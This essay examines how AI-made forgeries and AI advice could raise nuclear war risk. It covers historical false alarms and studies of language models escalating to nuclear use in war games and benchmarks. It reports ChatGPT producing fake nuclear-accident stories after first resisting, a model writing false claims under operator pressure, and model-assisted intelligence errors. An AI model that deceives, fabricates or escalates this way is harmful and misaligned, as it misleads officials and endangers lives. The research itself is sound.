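A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two others. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, as the third party hopes to. It was in academic journals by 1962, when Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* was published. Johnson's shorter version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, describes the main Cold War fear that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

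In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) had already looked at how such a war might start. He began with novels, because novelists had described the process in more detail than analysts had. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, somebody bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling thought the war in the novel started a little too easily. He wrote that accidents and mischief do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to attack.

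In Schelling's account, a false alarm is dangerous only if striking first brings a large advantage and each side knows that the other is thinking about it. A government whose weapons could survive a surprise attack can safely wait to find out what happened. Its enemy knows this and so has less reason to panic.

Schelling used American bombers as an example. Keeping some of them in the air at all times might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but it could still make an accidental war less likely, because the government would not fear losing them all on their runways.

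Many strategists came to regard catalytic war as unworkable or unlikely, partly because a terrorist group had little chance of getting the nuclear weapon it would need to start one. In Johnson's version, the third party needs only false information, perhaps planted so that each country blames the other. No catalytic nuclear war has happened, so the evidence consists of invented scenarios and real incidents that resemble parts of them.

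### False stories, impersonation and intrusion

The easiest way to deceive a government is to publish something false and hope that officials, or the people who pressure them, believe it. In early 2023 Pan asked ChatGPT for made-up stories of severe accidents and thefts of nuclear material at real, named facilities. ChatGPT did not readily comply at first, but then produced them. The stories included quotations from managers, plausible figures for radiation released and deaths, and a coherent technical cause such as a failed coolant pump. ChatGPT could also vary the style and language, which would make copies harder to spot.

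Pan worried that activists or commercial rivals might spread such stories in the debate over nuclear energy, and did not test whether anyone would believe them. In wartime, however, people who heard of an accident at a nuclear site would immediately ask whether the enemy had bombed it.

Today's models write much better than the ChatGPT of 2023, and their developers have trained them to refuse more harmful requests. But a request for a false accident report looks a lot like a request for a short story or an emergency exercise. The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is meant to detect signs of weapons development, which a false report about a broken pump doesn't contain.

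The experts whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed put disinformation among the most immediate threats, but the evidence is weaker for nuclear weapons than for biological and chemical ones. The experts agreed strongly about false information on biological and chemical attacks. The summary of their nuclear answers covers design and production instead. The nuclear danger appears in a separate list of trends, which describes false information about a state's capabilities or intentions leading to miscalculation and unintended escalation.

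Some governments probably already use AI for wartime propaganda. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes an AI-enabled influence operation around the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and judges that an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran it. Iran International describes a widely shared but fabricated report of an attack on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment site. Such a report is hard to dismiss without checking because the United States did bomb Fordow in June 2025.

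Someone who impersonates an official may need to convince only one listener, rather than the public. This was possible long before AI could clone voices. In November 2008, after terrorists attacked Mumbai, a hoaxer telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, pretending to be India's foreign minister, and threatened war. According to Pakistani press reports, the air force went on high alert for about a day. American officials then contacted the real minister, who said he had made no such call.

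AI can now copy a known voice or face from a short recording, so a listener can no longer rely on recognising the speaker. Calling the real minister back, which was the remedy in 2008, still works even if the imitation is perfect.

The most dangerous method, and by far the hardest, is to break into warning or communication systems and send false information through a channel the recipients trust. According to the Modern War Institute article, less sophisticated groups lack the means to attack early-warning satellites and radars, though Johnson expects AI to make such attacks easier. An intruder might also do harm just by cutting communications, since leaders who suddenly can't reach their forces may fear that an attack has begun.

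After testing GPT-4 in 2023, Lauren Kahn told Gaulkin that the model was "just another tool" for malicious people who exist anyway. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, but models' cyber abilities have grown greatly since. Fears about these abilities led the United States to restrict exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and an American official said the company's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

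"Classified systems" include many ordinary office networks, and finding a flaw in one is very different from feeding a believable false attack into a missile-warning centre. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Even so, Kahn's result is not reliable evidence about intrusion today.

### A false news story in December 2016

On 23 December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". He had believed a story on the website AWDnews that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria.

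The forgery was poor. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer defence minister, and its first paragraph contradicted its headline, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out. Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the story was "entirely false". The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* quotes a former Pakistani ambassador saying that Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry first. Asif deleted the tweet, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fake News, Real Consequences*.

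A quick public denial ended the matter. It helped that Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis with each other, and that Asif had issued a warning rather than a military order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks a similar mistake during a diplomatic crisis would be more dangerous.

Two years later reporters traced AWDnews to a network of more than 70 websites that spread Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. Reuters could not determine whether the Iranian government was behind them (*How Iran Spreads Disinformation Around The World*, 2018). Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters called, and said fake news was now something "anyone is capable of". The site had reached a defence minister despite having only about 12,000 visitors a month.

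This is the clearest case of a false story drawing a nuclear threat from a senior official of a nuclear-armed state. It doesn't prove that anybody tried to start a war, because nothing shows that the website's operators had Asif in mind. It also suggests that such deception doesn't require language models, since people wrote the story, badly, years before ChatGPT existed.

### False alarms in 1983 and 2018

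The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 resembles what a successful intruder into a warning system would want to produce, though it involved no deception. The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The alarm came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

The computers rated the warning as highly reliable, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted it. He thought a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the warning. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

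Petrov's judgement and the lack of radar confirmation kept the false alarm from being reported up the chain as a real attack. His superiors might also have doubted it if he had passed it on, so it's hard to say how close the world came to war. The case is only partly reassuring about deliberate deception, because the faulty satellite showed an attack that looked odd to an expert, and someone forging a warning would try to make it look realistic.

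The public in Hawaii believed a false warning on the morning of 13 January 2018, when the state's emergency agency sent an alert to phones and televisions saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The employee who sent it during an exercise later told investigators he had thought the attack was real. Less than two months earlier, North Korea had tested a missile capable of reaching the American mainland, so many people had no reason to doubt the alert. Some hid in bathtubs or called their families to say goodbye.

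The armed forces were not deceived, because their sensors showed no launch, and they confirmed this to the state within minutes. But the agency had no correction ready to send, and people waited 38 minutes for one to reach their phones, longer than a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive.

The public had no independent way to check the warning, but the people with authority over nuclear weapons had several. Public panic could still affect a nuclear crisis. For example, if North Korean officials had seen Americans running for shelter, they might have wondered whether the United States was about to attack and expected North Korea to retaliate.

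### Forged media in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls it a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers and notes that it quickly escalated to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

False reports spread throughout the fighting. In one video altered with AI, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Indian television channels also falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi. People on both sides passed off old footage and video game scenes as combat.

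After Indian strikes near the Pakistani city of Sargodha, people also claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the nearby Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak, and a forged official notice seemed to confirm it. The story was similar to the kind that Pan had got ChatGPT to write two years earlier. India's air force denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

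Most of the people known to have believed the forgeries were journalists and members of the public, but at least one was a government minister. A few days after the fighting ended, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was referring to a fake front page when he told the Senate that a British newspaper had called the country's air force the undisputed king of the skies.

No public evidence shows that either side's commanders ordered an attack because of a forgery. Both sides had radar, pilots and their own damage reports, so they did not need social media to learn whether they had lost an aircraft. The fighting stopped on 10 May, when Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on a direct line and they agreed to a ceasefire. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, though India denies that they mediated.

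Matt Korda of SIPRI was more worried a month later, saying that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. That is fair, but the strikes probably added far more to the risk than the disinformation did. The false stories may even have made it easier for the two sides to stop fighting, since large parts of both populations believed that their side had won.

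### Sensors, telephones and time to check

Skeptics can point out that in all four cases somebody checked and the false report went no further. A forged video also doesn't make missiles appear on radar. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, American leaders get warning of an attack from systems on the ground, in the air, at sea, in space and on computer networks, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. A deceiver would have to fool several of these systems at once with consistent false information. Having so many systems gives an intruder more places to try, but breaking into one would usually not be enough.

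Leaders can also check with each other directly. Schelling suggested in 1960 that after an accident or a third party's mischief, the American and Soviet governments should be able to assure each other that neither was treating it as an attack. They opened a hotline in 1963. Johnson accepts that in some of his scenarios, a private message between governments or software that detects forgeries might expose the deception in time.

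AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more generally that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. This is a good answer to the fear that a computer will launch missiles by itself, but it answers the risk of deception less well, because a deceiver is trying to influence those political decisions.

How much a false report should change a leader's mind depends on what the leader already expects. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack before the report arrived by how much more likely the report would be if the attack were real than if it were not. To take invented numbers, suppose a report of an attack is 1,000 times more likely if there really is one, but a radar that would miss a real attack only once in 100 times shows nothing.

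| Estimated chance that an attack is under way | In a calm period | In a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1 in a million | 1% |
| After the report | 0.1% | 91% |
| After the radar shows nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

A report that would almost certainly be false in a calm period can look almost certainly true in a crisis. The 2016 story may have done so little damage because it appeared in a calm period. One independent check greatly changes the probability in both cases, but a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear attack would still frighten any government, and it would want a second check quickly.

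Easy forgery partly protects people. If anyone can produce a convincing report of an attack, such reports become common when there is no attack, and a sensible leader should give them less weight. If a report is only 10 times as likely to appear when there is an attack as when there is none, instead of 1,000 times, it raises the estimate in a crisis to only 9 per cent, before anyone checks the radar. But the leader would then also give less weight to genuine messages, including a video of the rival president calling for calm.

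### Short decisions and public pressure

The skeptics' reply depends on leaders having time to check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that an American president might have less than 20 minutes after sensors detect a launch to decide whether to retaliate, because the United States is prepared to fire its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by one would reach the other in a few minutes.

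These very short deadlines apply when missiles are said to be already in flight, and that is the claim sensors can check best. A social media post alone is therefore unlikely to cause a launch within 20 minutes. An intruder who had corrupted the sensors might cause one, but that requires the hardest of the three kinds of attack.

Sensors are much less useful for disproving a false report that an enemy is preparing to attack, because radar shows nothing before a launch. Two of Johnson's scenarios rely on this. In one, a third party floods the internet with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move. In the other, hackers leak a forged video of generals plotting a first strike, and a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system picks it up. A government with good satellites could look for the launchers itself, but satellites cannot show that the generals' conversation never took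 place.

A government that fears an attack tomorrow has hours rather than minutes to investigate. It can question its sources, examine the video and telephone the other side. It may not believe a denial, since a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst and see what they expect to see, so they may not check very carefully who was responsible.

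Public opinion can add pressure on leaders even when they know the truth. The Modern War Institute article cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends more on their existing beliefs than on gullibility, so a forgery can succeed even if it is easy to disprove. A prime minister might know that a video of a massacre is fake and still find it hard to hold back while crowds demand revenge. How strong this pressure would be is uncertain. In May 2025 both countries' media were full of false and inflammatory reports, and both governments still agreed to stop fighting.

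Schelling's point about secure weapons helps explain why some countries are at more risk than others. The United States and Russia keep missiles on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so their leaders could in principle wait out a convincing warning, even if their plans allow them to launch on it. Johnson worries more about states that have weaker safeguards and command systems or think their survival is at stake, and names North Korea, Pakistan and India. If such a government feared losing a small arsenal on the ground, it would have a reason to act on a report before it had finished checking it.

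A forgery is unlikely to start a nuclear war between countries at peace. It is more likely to do harm during a war, by making one more false report believable or by discrediting a genuine offer to stop fighting. Language models can produce more forgeries and tailor them better to each audience, but there seems to be no published experiment on how much more often these forgeries deceive experienced officials. A deceiver can also try repeatedly, because they lose almost nothing when a story fails.

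### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can prepare for false warnings by checking their own systems before a crisis. One way is a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways someone might use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

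In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for all nuclear-armed states to carry out reviews that take AI into account. Williams thinks three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

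The main change would be to broaden what a review covers. Debate about AI and nuclear weapons has concentrated on keeping a "human in the loop" who must approve any launch. Williams thinks this is important but insufficient, because AI already affects intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider flow of information, and so may influence what that person believes. Reviewers would trace information from its source to the leader, checking at each step who could have falsified it and who would notice. They would consider a forged video that entered through an intelligence database, even if it never touched a launch system.

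The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that each nuclear-armed state can conduct its own review without negotiating with anyone. A country can therefore begin at once, which is a considerable advantage now that arms control talks have stalled. But other countries may learn little about the results, since a published list of weaknesses would help an intruder. If Pakistan improved its procedures in secret, India would have no particular reason to feel safer.

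Reviews would help most against intrusion. They would also help considerably against impersonation if they led governments to require a call back on a known line before anyone acts on an alarming message. They would help least against false stories aimed at the public. A review of Pakistan's nuclear forces would not have prevented Asif from reading the AWDnews story, but he might not have responded to it if ministers had been required to consult the foreign ministry before making nuclear threats.

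## Language models as advisers in nuclear crises

A government can form false beliefs about an enemy even when nobody tries to deceive it. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The armed forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) relays these details from CNN and thinks the episode could have led to war between the two countries.

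This model helped to write a report that people acted on, though it had no authority over weapons. Advice of this kind could push a government towards using nuclear weapons even if every government keeps its promise never to let a machine launch one.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). The paper lists no such statement from the other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel.

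According to AI Frontiers, an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's agreement a valuable first step but think much work remains.

The promises to keep a human "in the loop" mostly concern the final decision. Lin (2025) asks what the phrase would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. The president would still decide whether to launch, so the government would have kept its promise. Lin also asks whether the promise covers the people who assess early warnings or recommend targets. Both questions appear in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, his slides for a 2025 meeting of Pugwash, a scientists' arms control organisation.

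The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. One risk it describes is that software might give commanders a list of responses that omits more creative solutions. A leader could then choose freely from the list without having controlled which options were on it.

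It's hard to tell how much models already influence nuclear planning. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps interpret large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp think putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true, but the report on the Chinese ship was intelligence analysis, so a model can affect a nuclear crisis without being part of a nuclear command system.

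### Leaders who want support and leaders who trust too much

An aggressive leader might use a model to justify something they already want to do. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to let biases such as overconfidence shape their decisions. A model may not challenge such a leader much. A defence ministry that deployed a model would be its operator, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote false claims under pressure from an operator's instructions.

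Leaders have always been able to find human advisers who agree with them, though, so a flattering model adds little for the leader alone. It might have more effect on the people around the leader. A model can produce a long, well-written case for a strike in five minutes, and a general who objects could find it harder to hold out against a paper that seems to come from a neutral source.

A cautious leader is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. One blind spot is psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A model that describes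 a nuclear strike in calm, technical language could make this numbing worse.

AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to defer to a machine, because politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. In China, one man holds authority over nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

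This argument is strong for presidents but weaker for their staff. An analyst with a deadline has much less reason to insist on doing the work personally, and a president who reads the finished report may not know that a model helped to write it. AI Frontiers also notes that leaders in a hurry tend to stick with the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the first few days, and the government had time to reject them. If a model can draft options within minutes, its options may be the first that leaders hear.

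### Rivera's war games

In a war game, players make decisions for the sides in an invented conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play all the sides. The models they used are long out of date, but later studies have followed their approach.

Each game had eight nations, named after colours, and the same model ran all eight. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran 10 games for each combination of model and starting scenario, or 150 games in all.

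They scored each action by its severity:

| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Ordinary diplomacy | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's score for each day was the sum of the scores for its actions. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score rising from about 10 to 26 in the games that began in peace. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the jumps.

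GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per two-week game in the peaceful opening. These were only 0.21 per cent of its actions, but the eight nations together took nearly 600 actions in a game. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, once explained an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." It averaged about 20 nuclear attacks per game in the same opening.

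Despite these attacks, GPT-4-Base had a slightly lower average escalation score than GPT-3.5, 19 against 21. Under the scoring system, five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 took many more actions. The average score is therefore a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war, and the number of nuclear attacks is more useful.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

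*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) simulated a nuclear crisis more closely and used newer models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

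On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of these options but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose choice it had replaced.

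The table shows how often each model reached certain rungs on this ladder, as a share of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to attack cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
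| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, hence the widely reported figure of 95 per cent, which is a share of games, not of decisions. The figure probably overstates nuclear use somewhat, because Payne's ladder places a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat still passed the level for use. Accidents also pushed some moves above the level the model had chosen, including both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

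Eight of the 30 options were forms of backing down, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest option they chose, a return to the starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of moves. Nuclear threats were often ineffective, as the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of its games. In one, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The accident program turned this into all-out war. Payne concludes that a model tested only without time pressure could wrongly appear safe. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines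 may not explain the whole change.

Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions about rare events. Claude never started an all-out war in its 14 games, but a model that did so in 19 per cent of games would have about a 5 per cent chance of starting none in 14, since 0.81^14 is about 0.05.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI used many more questions and a much simpler format. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the countries involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each of eight American and Chinese models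 every question five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

An escalation question describes a crisis and asks what one country should do. The possible answers are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

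The models often gave different answers to the same question. The table's first column gives the share of escalation questions on which all five of a model's answers were the same. The second gives the share on which the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
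| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so even a cautious leader who asks only once may get an answer that depends heavily on chance. An aggressive leader could exploit this by asking repeatedly. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five when asked about a particular crisis, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8^5), and can then show colleagues only the answer they wanted.

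Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows a good deal of randomness. A ministry could lower this setting to get the same answer more often, but a model that was close to choosing another option might still switch if somebody reworded the question. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

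Some models gave nuclear answers more often when the researchers added sentences to the question saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a smaller, tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed.

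The order of the answers had little effect on the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the five options every time, so a model with no preference for position would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. The actual figures ranged from about 17 to 23 per cent. On the arms control questions, which had only two options, Llama chose the second one 65 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues don't consider this a major concern, but an official who asked Llama such a question once could get an answer that depended partly on which option they had typed first.

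Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the wording. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to them. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

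If models have the same associations when they predict what a country will do, an American official in a crisis might get restrained advice about the United States and alarming forecasts about North Korea, which could encourage a preemptive strike. The benchmark tested only recommendations, though, so it doesn't show whether forecasts would differ in this way.

### Whether the games resemble real crises

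Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was larger. A big enough lead ended the game in victory. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory, which may be the simplest explanation for why no model ever made one. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a player could win by launching one when the other side did not.

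The scenarios also encouraged escalation. According to one, "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and success required decisive nuclear action. This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In another, the side with more territory at the deadline won all the minerals. A player who is losing on the last turn of such a game has little reason to hold back, whereas a real leader who loses a mine still has a country to protect.

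Even so, the rules can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same rules, in a scenario about keeping allies, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Every other game included a move at the level of nuclear use. Payne's results are therefore better evidence that models differ from one another than that models in general would use nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

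The benchmark offered no territory to win, and its models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. Part of the gap between this figure and the 95 per cent in Payne's study arises because the 95 per cent is a share of games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a low rate per answer can still produce a substantial chance of at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

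Models may also treat these exercises as fiction. Rivera and colleagues did not tell the models that they were in a simulation, and told them that their actions would have real-world consequences. But countries called Red and Purple look invented, and so do leaders called "President Alpha" and "Premier Beta". A model that has learned from Cold War thrillers and strategy books might continue the story the way those books usually do. Rivera and colleagues similarly suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models may have picked up this emphasis.

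If so, models might be more careful in a real crisis than in games. This is hard to test, because any safe test also has to use an invented crisis. The report on the Chinese ship concerned a real crisis, but its error was factual, so it isn't evidence of whether the model would have recommended an attack.

### What a fair human comparison would need

People escalate in war games too, including senior leaders in scenarios with weapons of mass destruction. Yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People behave differently in games, where nobody can die, so comparing models in games with leaders in real life would make the models look far more dangerous than they are. Payne adds that eighty years is a short record, and that human restraint may seem stronger than it is because no crisis has tested it hard enough.

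A few studies have compared language models directly with people. In *AI nuclear integration*, an experiment with people and two language models, both models launched nuclear weapons more readily than the people, and neither could reliably explain why. Jensen and colleagues also cite a war game about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which the models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. These results are some evidence that models escalate more than people, but the war game used models from 2024 or earlier.

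Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They explain that experts disagree so strongly about such questions that a comparison would have required a wide range of experts. They want future researchers to collect human answers, which would be especially useful for interpreting the inconsistency results. If a single expert, asked each question five times, also changed their answer on half the questions, the models would look much less erratic. Disagreement between experts would not be a fair substitute for this test, because a leader expects each adviser to give roughly the same advice from morning to afternoon, even if advisers differ from one another.

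Nobody plans to replace a president with a model, so the main question is how a model's advice would affect officials' decisions, and comparing models with people would not answer it. A better experiment would give the same crisis to several groups of experienced officials, some working alone, some with human advisers and some with a model, and compare their decisions. Officials might ignore a hawkish model, and a moderate one could do harm by making them more confident in a bad plan.

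The researchers would also need to record what each official wanted to do before hearing any advice, to separate the aggressive leader from the cautious one. *Devil on the Shoulder (2026)*, a conference paper, argues that AI advice may bias decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Such an experiment could test this directly, and could also detect the opposite mistake, in which officials distrust a model that is right.

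### Using models to understand escalation

Some specialists think that models could make nuclear crises safer. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help officials "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible governments cannot leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. Payne, whose results worry many people, also wants to use models this way. Models can play thousands of games, which would take human players decades, and so might reveal dangerous situations that nobody had thought of. But Payne says researchers must first establish where models reason like people and where they don't.

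Scharre and Depp have argued since 2024 that AI in nuclear operations brings both opportunities and risks. They cite its use in protecting nuclear command systems from hackers as an example of progress. This use offers a real benefit without making the president rely on a model's interpretation of the evidence. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) is more wary of AI advice, because systems that promise speed and precision can introduce new biases. But it also describes how leaders' rigid assumptions and misperceptions brought governments close to catastrophe in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

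Payne's games suggest that officials should be careful about using models to predict an enemy's next move. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, with two-thirds of them close to what the opponent did. But in one game, when Claude was far ahead with one turn left before the deadline, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear war and won. Crises are dangerous largely because people stop behaving as they did before, and forecasts based on past behaviour are likely to fail when that happens.

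Models may be more useful for suggesting options that officials have overlooked. Jensen and colleagues asked a small sample of their questions again, adding "None of the above" as a choice. On arms control, where the original options were only to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperating on certain conditions instead. Across all subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most were close to what the same model usually chose, but eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.
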